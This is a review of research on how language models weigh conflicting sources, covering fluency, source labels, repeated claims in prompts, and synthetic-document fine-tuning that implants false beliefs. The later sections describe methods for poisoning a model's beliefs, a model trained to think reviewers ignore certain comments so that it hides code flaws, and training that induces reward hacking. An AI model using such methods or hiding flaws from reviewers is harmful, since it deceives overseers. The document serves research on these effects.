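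Some of these edits changed more than they were meant to. One of the changes meant to increase relevance added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, so it also made the paragraph clearer. Some of the style edits replaced most of the paragraph and may have lost useful content. Claude Instant did the rewriting, and its prose gave the paragraphs no general advantage, which counts against the idea that models simply trust machine-written text.

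*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. Each question came with a passage from Wikipedia and a passage that a language model had written to answer it. The two passages supported different answers, only one of which was correct, and the model being tested had given each answer when it saw that passage alone. Accuracy was 71% to 95% when the machine-written passage was correct, but 15% to 22% when the Wikipedia passage was. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 were all biased towards machine-written passages, including those written by other models.

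The paper measures the preference with a score called DiffGR:

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

In this formula, ρ_gen is the share of answers that match the generated passage and ρ_ret is the share that match the retrieved one. The score is 1 if the model always follows the generated passage and −1 if it always follows the retrieved one. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the shares were 67.8% and 12.9%, which gives a score of 0.68. This test used only questions on which the model's unaided answer matched neither passage, so GPT-3.5 was not just choosing the passage that agreed with its parametric knowledge.

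The experimenters kept the two kinds of passage within 3% of each other in average length, but the generated passages shared more words with the question because the model had written them as direct replies. On one set of questions, word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The preference for generated passages was generally stronger where the two passages differed more in their similarity to the question. Retrieved passages with little overlap often required the reader to recognize a synonym or make an inference.

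The generated passages were also complete, while retrieval software had cut the Wikipedia articles at a fixed length, often in the middle of an explanation. To test whether this mattered, the experimenters let the model write longer passages and then cut them to the same length as the Wikipedia ones. They used only questions for which the cut and uncut versions were about equally similar to the question. Cutting lowered DiffGR on Natural Questions from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B. Cutting only at the ends of sentences produced nearly the same drop, so the missing content mattered far more than the broken sentences.

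Models still preferred the generated passages after cutting, perhaps partly or entirely because those passages were more similar to the question. Chen and colleagues reduced both differences by comparing human passages with rewrites of the same passages. When GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 answered questions from such pairs, they showed no overall preference for text they had written themselves. They did favour passages that closely matched the user's question, as in ConflictingQA. The strong preference in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* therefore probably arose more because the generated passages were complete, direct answers than because they were well written.

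### Whether models reject unreliable kinds of document

Style also shows what kind of document a text is. A short story and an encyclopedia entry can be equally fluent, but only the entry is presented as fact. The Synthetic Media Literacy Test (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025, *The SMeL Test*) checks whether models act on this difference. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to fan fiction and conspiratorial texts with no named author. Each document had a matching source label, usually a web address, and the prompts included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

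The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one give different figures, such as an agency budget of $11 billion in an encyclopedia entry and $9.5 billion in a story. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out any fact that appears only in the unreliable document. The table gives failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was *Britannica*.

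| Model | Only fan fiction has an answer | Fan fiction contradicts *Britannica* | Summary with both in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

o3 almost always followed *Britannica* when the two documents disagreed, but it almost never refused to answer when fan fiction was all it had. It could evidently tell the documents apart without being able to leave the worse one unused. Ahdritz and Kleiman found the same gap in written reasoning. In one case, Gemini noted that fan fiction is creative writing and should be used with caution. It then described a grant program that existed only in the story.

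Models that reason before answering did better when sources disagreed. Ahdritz and Kleiman say this advantage holds for all three tasks, but their figures for summaries are less favorable. o3 included unreliable facts more often than GPT-4o in 11 of the 12 pairings of sources, and only Gemini did clearly better than GPT-4o in most pairings.

The SMeL Test doesn't isolate the effect of style, because each document's address changed along with its wording. A model could ignore fan fiction just because its address was a fan fiction site's. Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a conflicting detail such as the color of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these pairs, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic ones. Gemini failed on 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest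 that the articles were harder to tell apart because both were written in the style of news.

Gemini answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases on the real articles, which accounted for most of its failures. When the experimenters asked for an explanation of one of these answers, its response identified the Reuters article as the more trustworthy of the two. Many readers would think it reasonable to stay unsure about a shirt color in that situation. The test counts this as a failure, so the score alone doesn't show how often the model gave the worse source's answer.

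In the earlier ConflictingQA study, Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and gave no warning about unreliable pages, and signs of quality had little effect on the models. The SMeL Test included addresses and a warning, and the newer models used such signs well when sources directly conflicted but poorly otherwise. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of this improvement came from better models.

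### Judging an answer and believing a source

Developers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers. Chen and colleagues review several studies that found these judges sensitive to style. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that judges favored long answers and their own answers. Wu and Aji (2023) found that judges could rate an answer with factual errors above one that was too short or had poor grammar. Wang and colleagues cite Ohi and colleagues (2024) for "likelihood bias", a link between an answer's low perplexity and the scores judges give it.

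These findings come from models acting as judges, so they don't by themselves show that models believe polished text. A judge rates the quality of a piece of writing, which legitimately includes fluency and thoroughness, whereas a model answering from sources has to pick one claim over another. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of task by asking models to rate the same passages from 1 to 5, either for quality or for suitability for answering a given question.

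When asked to rate quality, GPT-3.5 gave human passages from Natural Questions an average of 4.00 and its own rewrites 4.13, a small but significant difference. The difference was no longer significant when the prompt asked about suitability instead. On the same passages, LLaMA 2's preference for its own rewrites grew from 0.24 points for quality to 0.56 for suitability. The claim in the paper's title, that models are "not biased" in retrieval, fits GPT-3.5 better than it fits LLaMA 2.

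Chen and colleagues also put false answers into the machine-written passages and compared them with correct human ones. Both models rated their own false passages higher for quality. When asked about suitability, GPT-3.5 favored the correct human passages, while LLaMA 2 still favored its own false ones on Natural Questions. In the answering task, however, Chen and colleagues report that factual accuracy significantly influenced both models, even when they had no prior knowledge of the question. It isn't obvious how a model could identify the correct answer then. The false passages came from replacing the right answer with a wrong one, so some may have contained inconsistencies that revealed the error.

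Wan and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and use. When models rated how convincing each paragraph was on its own, the ratings had little relation to the paragraphs' win rates. A model may therefore rate a polished page highly and still take its answer from another, so the biases of model judges are weak evidence about which sources a model will rely on.

### Separating fluency from relevance and completeness

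To test whether fluency makes a source more believable, an experiment would have to vary how predictable the wording is while holding constant the claim, the length, the completeness and the match with the question. None of the experiments on reading does all of this. Those that compare rewrites of the same passage come closest, but a rewrite can still state the answer more directly than the original. The perplexity results in ConflictingQA are correlations across web pages that differed in many other ways.

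Relevance and completeness are also reasonable grounds for using a passage. A model needs fewer steps to find an answer that a text states plainly than one that a fragment only implies, so it may follow the clearer text without treating it as more trustworthy. This is a problem when the clearer text is wrong, but the cause is not a bias toward good prose.

The evidence for source bias in search is much stronger than the evidence that fluent prose sways language models. At least for models trained on relevance labels, source bias appears across many models and collections and remains after controlling for length, and only its cause is seriously disputed. The evidence on fluent prose is mixed, and most of it comes from models released in 2023. On present evidence, the author of a false page would gain more from repeating the user's question and answering it directly than from improving the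 style.

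## Experiments on repetition within the prompt

Most of the experiments on style gave each side of a disagreement one passage, but a real search often returns several pages on one side and few on the other. Xie and colleagues (2024) and Jin and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to follow the majority of the documents in their context, but a majority normally has more sources and more text. An experimenter has to vary these separately to learn which of them sways a model.

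### Which sources models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used facts about invented people, buildings and organizations, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They took 373 fictional entities from an earlier dataset and changed one attribute at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of records that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, a business owner named Sarah Kim was born in August 1987 according to one record and in October 1986 according to the other. Nothing else in the records favors either date.

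Each prompt presented the two records as tables, which kept writing style out of the comparison, then asked for the disputed value and offered the two versions as options A and B. All 13 models were open-weight (anyone can download their parameters) and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Schuster and colleagues used the probabilities the models gave the tokens "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to 1, rather than written answers. They also ran every pair in both orders, because many models favored a table based on its position.

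The measure of source preference compares two versions of the same prompt:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.62 when A's table is attributed to a civil registry and the other table to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry on this question is 12 percentage points. Averaging this difference over all the pairs gives the model's preference for one type of source over another. The formula subtracts the probability without sources so that a value the model already finds more likely isn't counted as a preference for its source.

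The sources were invented too. They included the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a newspaper called the Arvenholm Examiner, private individuals with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. Every model preferred a table with any of these sources to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. This ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instruction or changed the answer tokens.

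Models also favored newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. The preference disappeared when the prompt presented the newspapers' circulation figures as article IDs, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

### Repeated text compared with additional endorsers

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media users' version, whose support they increased in three ways: they gave two users a copy each, gave one user both copies, or named two users above a single copy. The figures below are the average change in source preference, in points, compared with one user and one table.

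| Social media users named | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 (starting point) | 30.04 |
| Two | 6.17 | 33.90 |

A second copy of the table moved the preference by about 28 to 30 points, whether or not it came from a new user. A second user moved it by only about 4 to 6 points. If the models were counting endorsers, two users sharing one table would have moved them more than one user supplying two copies, but the reverse happened. All 13 models favored the users' version when its table appeared twice, even if the same user had supplied both copies, but still preferred the government's version when two users shared one table. The figures are averages of absolute changes, so the differences between them are approximate, but the difference between the columns is too large for this to matter much.

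By Bayes' rule, a second copy from the same user adds no evidence. Yet repetition swayed the models more than the difference between a government agency and an anonymous account did, although that difference was sometimes small. Gemma-3-4B, for example, preferred government to social media by only 3.4 points, while repetition shifted its preference by 33.2. In a harder test, the same model preferred a government table to one with no source by 29.6 points, but repeating the unsourced table shifted its preference by 45.9, enough to reverse it. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so the labels did weaken its effect somewhat.

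These results suggest that repeated text influenced the models, but they don't show which feature of the text mattered. The second copy repeated every word of the record and added a third table to the prompt, so the models may have responded to the repeated words or to the number of tables on each side. A second name in a heading is also easy to overlook because it adds only a few tokens, while a second table adds a dozen lines. A sentence describing the second user's endorsement might have had more effect than the name alone.

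The repetition experiments did not let models decline to answer, so they could not show whether a model would rather abstain than follow the repeated table. In a separate test of source preferences, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no sources, most models gave this option very little probability, but three gave it averages of 44% to 59%. None of the models reasoned before answering. Instructions to ignore repetition weakened its effect, as did further training of one model. The experiments do not establish what happens in ordinary search systems, where the copies are seldom identical.

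### Paraphrases compared with distinct documents

Web pages that copy a claim often reword it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used a dataset called GroupQA to test whether models discount such copies. GroupQA has 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from Google searches, about nine per question. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and two other models labelled each passage as support for "yes" or "no". The models being tested saw only the text of each passage, without its web address or date.

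In each trial, Naphade first asked the model a question without any passages, then supplied up to ten passages that all opposed its answer and checked whether the answer flipped. The passages were either distinct texts from different pages or machine-written paraphrases of a single text. The last two columns of the table give the average number of passages needed to flip an answer, counting only answers that flipped.

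| Model | Flipped by distinct passages | Flipped by paraphrases | Distinct passages needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct passages did in all four models, but on average they needed more passages to do it. Naphade's curves for Llama show how this can happen. Distinct passages flipped more answers when the context held only one or two passages, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. The averages also depend on which answers flipped. If later paraphrases change some answers that distinct passages never change, they raise both the flip rate and the average number of passages needed.

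The flips that came after more than one paraphrase are the best evidence here for an effect of repetition. The paraphrases all have the same content, so a second one shouldn't change the answer if the first didn't. Answers flipped after around two paraphrases on average, so many flipped only once the model had read the same content more than once. Some of those flips may have come from wording, because a later paraphrase can state the claim more plainly than an earlier one.

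The claim that paraphrases persuade models more than distinct passages is less well supported. GroupQA has fewer than five passages per side on average, while a language model can write any number of paraphrases. If the distinct passages ran out first, there were more chances for a paraphrase to flip an answer. Naphade does not say how many passages each condition used for each question.

The differences are also fairly small for the size of the sample. Naphade used about 200 questions, and if the two conditions were independent samples of that size, chance could produce a gap of about nine points. Only Gemini's gap of 11.9 points clearly exceeds this, though DeepSeek's is close to it. But using the same questions in both conditions would make the comparison more precise, and all four gaps are in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The caption to the curves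 for all four models still makes a weaker claim than the main text. It describes paraphrases as "often matching or approaching the power of distinct evidence", though even that would be far more influence than they should have.

Another problem is that Llama's curves start at different points. A single paraphrase has nothing to repeat, so it should flip about as many answers as a single original passage, but Llama responded more to the original. Either the rewriting had made the passages less persuasive, or the passages chosen for paraphrasing were weaker to begin with. Either would mean that the two conditions differed in more than repetition.

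Opposing evidence in the context made repetition less effective. When Naphade began with one passage on each side, it took more added passages to change the models' answers, and the effect of adding paraphrases levelled off sooner. With this setup, distinct passages had more effect than paraphrases in Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller models did not show this consistently, and some still responded more to paraphrases. Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the passage supporting it came first.

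Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a point. But the prompt asked for this reasoning only after the model had given an answer, so the reasoning could just justify that answer. The result is therefore little evidence about models that reason first.

The models also could not reliably identify what had influenced them. Naphade asked Llama which passage would change its decision most if removed, then tested this by removing each passage in turn. Llama was right for 26% of the questions, compared with 11% expected from random guessing among nine passages. When several passages repeat a claim, removing one can leave the answer unchanged because the other copies remain, so a claim that determines the answer may seem to have no influential source.

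### A check on the reported effect of model size

Naphade also reports that larger models respond less to documents, based on a measure called plasticity:

plasticity = average over questions of |P(yes | question and documents) − P(yes | question)|

The vertical bars mean that a shift counts the same in either direction. If documents raise the probability of "yes" by 0.3 for one question and lower it by 0.3 for another, plasticity is 0.3. Comparing the average probability of "yes" with and without the documents would give 0, because the two shifts cancel.

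Naphade reports a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and concludes that the smaller model is about ten times as volatile. The formula for plasticity averages absolute shifts, but these figures seem to be differences between averages. Llama's average probability of "yes" rose from 0.681 without documents to 0.688 with them, a difference of 0.007. DeepSeek's rose from 0.551 to 0.629, or 0.078. An average of absolute shifts cannot be smaller than the shift in the average, yet DeepSeek's reported plasticity is slightly smaller, even allowing for rounding. If both figures come from the same questions, 0.075 cannot be the quantity in the formula.

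Naphade's own curve for ten Llama and Qwen models also contradicts the tenfold difference. It estimates plasticity as 0.180 × size^−0.097, with size in billions of parameters, which gives about 0.15 for a model of 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one of 70 billion. The second value is 16 times the figure reported for Llama. Larger models may resist documents somewhat more, but the curve implies that plasticity falls by only about a fifth between these two sizes. The flip rates do not depend on this measure, so the error does not affect them.

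### Repeated statements in a long text

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested a simpler kind of repetition, without separate documents or named sources. They took Wikipedia text of about 5,000 words and inserted three incompatible statements, for example that the capital of an invented country is Dralveth, that it is Fyrundell, and that it is Zequarith. Each statement appeared once, twice or five times. They also varied where the statements appeared and whether the surrounding article was on a related topic. Then they asked language models for the capital.

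They report the effect of repetition as an odds ratio comparing a repeated statement with one that appears once. An odds ratio of 8 means the repeated statement has eight times the weight of each alternative. If the three statements were otherwise equally likely, the model would choose the repeated one 8 times in 10. The table gives results for four of the models, first from the probabilities they gave to the three names and then from their written answers.

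| Model | Stated twice (probabilities) | Stated five times (probabilities) | Stated five times (written answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.86 | 21.19 | 92.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.83 | 25.89 | 181.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.42 | 63.05 | 89.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.63 | 2.34 | 138.50 |

Much of the effect came from the first repeat, and in Llama-3.3-70B five statements had less effect than two. As in Metales and colleagues' tests with news reports, the number of copies alone would not explain this. These odds ratios apply only when the statements appear together at the start of an unrelated article. Moving the statements elsewhere changed the effect, sometimes greatly.

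The results depended as much on the method of measurement as on the model. Llama-3.3-70B was the least susceptible of the eight open models when measured by its probabilities, but its written answers almost always followed the repeated statement. The figures for written answers exclude those that mentioned more than one name or declined to choose, which were about 31% of this model's answers. The most probable name matched the written answer only 68% of the time across all eight models. Schuster and colleagues measured only probabilities, so their results may not predict exactly what the same models would write.

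Most models chose one statement without mentioning the contradiction. In a trial with 50 texts, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually declined to choose, which is the best response when no statement has better support. Kurfalı and Östling stopped testing these two models after that trial, partly to save money. The smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano rarely mentioned the contradiction, and both favored a statement that appeared five times.

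Later models don't reliably point out such conflicts either. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that when models read texts of about 1,000 words containing two conflicting names, they almost always gave a single answer. The prompt had told them to answer with only a full name, which discourages mentioning a conflict. Without that instruction, they mentioned more of the contradictions but still left most of them unmentioned.

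### How copying could produce the effect

A model might favor repeated text without judging whether it is true. Language models use earlier text through components called attention heads. Each head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the earlier positions, then combines the information there in proportion to those weights. If three tables each contain a birth date and a head splits its weight equally among them, a date that appears in two of the tables supplies two-thirds of the information the head passes on.

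Some attention heads specialize in copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described these "induction heads" in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose "Capital" comes just before "Dralveth" in a text, and the model later reaches "Capital" again. An earlier head has already stored, at the position of "Dralveth", that "Capital" came before it. The induction head uses this information to find that position and raises the probability of "Dralveth" as the next word. If "Capital" comes before "Dralveth" in two places and before "Zequarith" in one, two of the three matching positions hold "Dralveth".

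Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short phase of training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. In small models, disabling the heads weakened this ability. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, so copying may be only part of what the heads do in them.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied why models sometimes write the same sentence over and over. They repeated a sentence in the context and measured the probability of its words the next time. The probability tended to rise with each repeat, and it rose more for sentences that were likely to begin with. They call this self-reinforcement. Each copy lowers the perplexity of the next, which makes a further copy more likely. In a search system, the copies come from the documents instead of the model's own writing, but they could raise the probability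 of the repeated claim in the same way.

Copying explains some of the experiments better than others. In Kurfalı and Östling's test, the answer is the repeated name itself, so a copying head could supply it directly. In Schuster and colleagues' test, the answer is a letter, so the model must first match the repeated value to an option. In Naphade's test, the answer is "yes" or "no" and the paraphrases vary the wording, so copying exact words cannot fully explain the result. A model might respond to several passages with similar meanings, or it might have learned in training that frequent claims are more often true.

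Neither Schuster and colleagues nor Naphade traced their results to any of these mechanisms. The former measured only answer probabilities, and Naphade lists the lack of an internal analysis as a limitation. In *Conflict Blindness*, a talk on their research, Kurfalı and Östling (2026) say that behavior alone does not explain why the conflict disappears from the answer. The model may never represent the conflict internally, may represent it and then lose it, or may retain it while repetition decides the answer. They propose to examine the model's internal activity layer by layer and to alter it during processing. One could test the copying explanation by disabling the copying heads and checking whether a second table still changed the answer.

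### Choosing a claim and rating it as true

If repetition works mainly through copying, a model could choose a repeated claim without rating it as more true. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) measured ratings directly. A model played a social media user and read five short news feeds in sequence. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other posts appeared only once. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, with a separate run for each quality. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored than new ones.

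| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma's result closely resembles the illusory truth effect in people, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every measure, with the largest increase for importance, so it may have responded to familiarity in general. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly. Earlier, Griffin and colleagues (2023) found that repetition raised only truth ratings, but they tested just one OpenAI model, which is no longer available.

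Three of these experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. In Schuster and colleagues' test, it favored the repeated table. In Kurfalı and Östling's, it strongly favored a statement that appeared five times, both in its probabilities and in its written answers. Yet its truth ratings barely changed. The tasks differ in other ways, but these results suggest that repetition can determine which claim a model reports without making the model rate it as much more credible.

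Bouleimen and colleagues compared statements shown five times with statements never shown, so a single exposure might have produced the whole difference in ratings. The model could also comment on posts or share them, so some high ratings may have come from consistency with its own earlier reactions. Ratings also depended on the other posts in the feed. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together accounted for 6.4%.

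### Newer models and reasoning

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and the main tests did not let them reason before answering. Bouleimen and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work. More recent results suggest that not all models strongly prefer repeated text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* uses the effect of a single message to predict the effect of repeated messages. Most of its models discounted exact repeats much more heavily than predicted, which suggests that they are at least somewhat sensitive to copying.

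Newer models differ even in the direction of the effect, as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Reasoning might help a model detect that two passages are copies, but a fair test would run the same model on the same documents with reasoning on and off. Shao and colleagues did not make that comparison, so the accuracy of their two reasoning models doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

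## Experiments on repetition in training data

Repeating a claim in the training text can affect every later answer, because training changes the model's parameters, whereas repeating it in a prompt affects only that conversation. After training, the model can state the claim even when the user has supplied no document.

Suppose a training corpus contains thousands of pages that give 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, about 100 degrees too high. For each page, the training program compares the model's prediction of every next token with the token on the page, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. Each page therefore makes the model more likely to predict "450", and the adjustments shrink only as the model learns to predict that figure. The calculation is the same whether or not the pages are independent, so a thousand copies of one mistaken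 recipe could teach the model the same figure as a thousand separate baking trials.

The claim's origin is also harder to trace. Naphade could remove one passage from a prompt and ask again, but doing the same for training text means retraining the model without the suspect pages, which is rarely affordable. The user sees an answer with no source attached, and the model contains no record of which pages it learned each claim from.

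False text can enter a corpus by accident, as when many sites copy the same outdated advice, or by design, as some propaganda sites are said to attempt. But the web contains true and false accounts of most subjects, so it is hard to tell afterwards what effect repetition had. Researchers get a clearer answer by planting a false claim in the training data of their own model.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

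Researchers usually study repetition in training data through synthetic document fine-tuning. They choose a false claim and describe a world in which it is true. A language model then writes many kinds of document, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. The researchers train a second model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text, then question it without including any of them in the prompt.

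Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, studied the technique at Anthropic as a possible safety tool, for example to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. In the main experiments they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents. They list twelve false claims in three groups. Four concerned events after the model's original training data ended. Four concerned earlier events, such as a Delaware judge upholding the Tesla pay package that she had struck down. The other four were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

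On the easier tests, which used multiple-choice and open questions about the subject, the trained models in all three groups gave answers that fit the false claim more often than the original models did. The strictest test showed the model full descriptions of the true and false versions and asked it to reason about which was more likely. On this test, belief in the false version fell steadily from the most plausible group to the least. After training on the gravity documents, Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem but rejected the law when it saw the two versions side by side.

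Some of the results for recent events look stronger than they are. Wang and colleagues chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the original models sometimes assigned the false version a higher probability before any training. The scores for open questions about events also exclude refusals, which made up about 20% of the trained models' answers and 50% of the original models'.

The split over gravity makes it hard to say whether Haiku "believed" the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of these results, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments fits this description, because a model acted on a claim that it rejected when asked. They trained the model on the claim that human reviewers always ignore code below a certain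 kind of comment, then instructed it to hide flaws in the code it wrote. It sometimes added such comments, although it almost always recognized the claim as false in the strictest test. But stating the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so this behavior did not require training.

### How well implanted claims survive a challenge

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried to persuade the original model with the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude had written for each claim.

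Both the trained and the prompted models applied most claims when answering indirect questions, so these questions did not distinguish the two methods. For example, a model that accepts 450°F for cakes should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for it when estimating a bakery's oven maintenance costs. Training on text can also change how a model behaves, not just what it says. In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring without demonstrating it. Depending on the documents, the models then exploited such flaws more often or less often. This spread may have limits, however. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that political shifts from training on conversations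 weakened as questions moved further from the original topic.

When Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims, prompted models often gave them up, while trained models mostly kept them and sometimes argued back with details from the invented documents. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns.

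The clearest difference between repetition in training and repetition in a prompt is that training changes the model's parametric knowledge. A claim in the prompt leaves that knowledge intact, so the model can fall back on it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried a compromise, training models on documents that each followed a short statement of the false claim, so that the models would learn to accept whatever such a statement contained. These models held to claims in the prompt better than models without this training, but still gave way to push-back more easily than models trained on documents about the claim itself.

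The table shows how results varied with the claim's plausibility. The last column comes from a separate experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to tell false statements from true ones on subjects outside the probe's training data.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result when challenged | Could the probe detect it? |
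|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Yes |

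The probe's success does not prove that the model disbelieved the claims it detected. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that vocabulary instead. An ordinary probe, trained only on general knowledge, classed most implanted claims as true, but it did the same for claims supplied in a prompt. Prompted models readily dropped those claims, so a "true" result from the ordinary probe is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a claim.

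Claims were hard to train into the model mainly when the original model had given them a low probability. That probability, measured on questions with one true and one false option, explained about 60% of the variation in training success on most tests. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success much less well. Strong prior knowledge should make a reader harder to persuade, so this pattern is partly what Bayes' rule requires. But the 40,000 documents all came from one invented description, so they count as at most one report, and the model needed far more persuasion than one report provides to accept that Roman concrete absorbs methane.

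Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and prompted it to think critically about contradictions and the reliability of its knowledge. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to its belief in the claims, and the model changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still concluded that 450°F was right. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in implanted claims stayed level or rose with size. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may since have trained others to question what they have learned.

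### Training on claims marked false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model, like a careful reader, would disregard claims in a document labeled as false. They put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, saying that it had been inserted into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also summarized the claim and pointed out which parts of the document were untrue.

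Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Yet when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a labelled document and asked whether the text was trustworthy, it easily identified the warning and recognized the document as false.

A plausible explanation is that the warning takes up only the first lines, and the model must still predict the hundreds of tokens that follow, all of which assume the claim. Learning the claim makes those tokens easier to predict whether or not the claim is true. The model could instead learn that only documents with this warning say such things, but nothing in the training forces it to.

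Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which it was told that certain claims were false and instructed to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document was less effective, blocking the egregious claims but not all the others.

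These documents differ from a typical fact-check, which states a false claim briefly and spends most of its length on the evidence against it. A model trained on a fact-check has to predict the rebuttal as well as the claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence about labelled satire, fiction or archived propaganda than about articles that debunk a rumor.

Training also changed how the model judged the documents. The original Llama rated the synthetic documents on most subjects as highly artificial, yet still learned from them. The trained versions rated documents on their own subject as more realistic than the original had and, for some of the more plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The trained models could not reliably report what had happened to them. When told that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, they sometimes named the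 implanted subject. They did so about as often when told that they had learned something true, so their answers reflected the subject's prominence rather than any suspicion that it was false.

### Learning which sources are reliable

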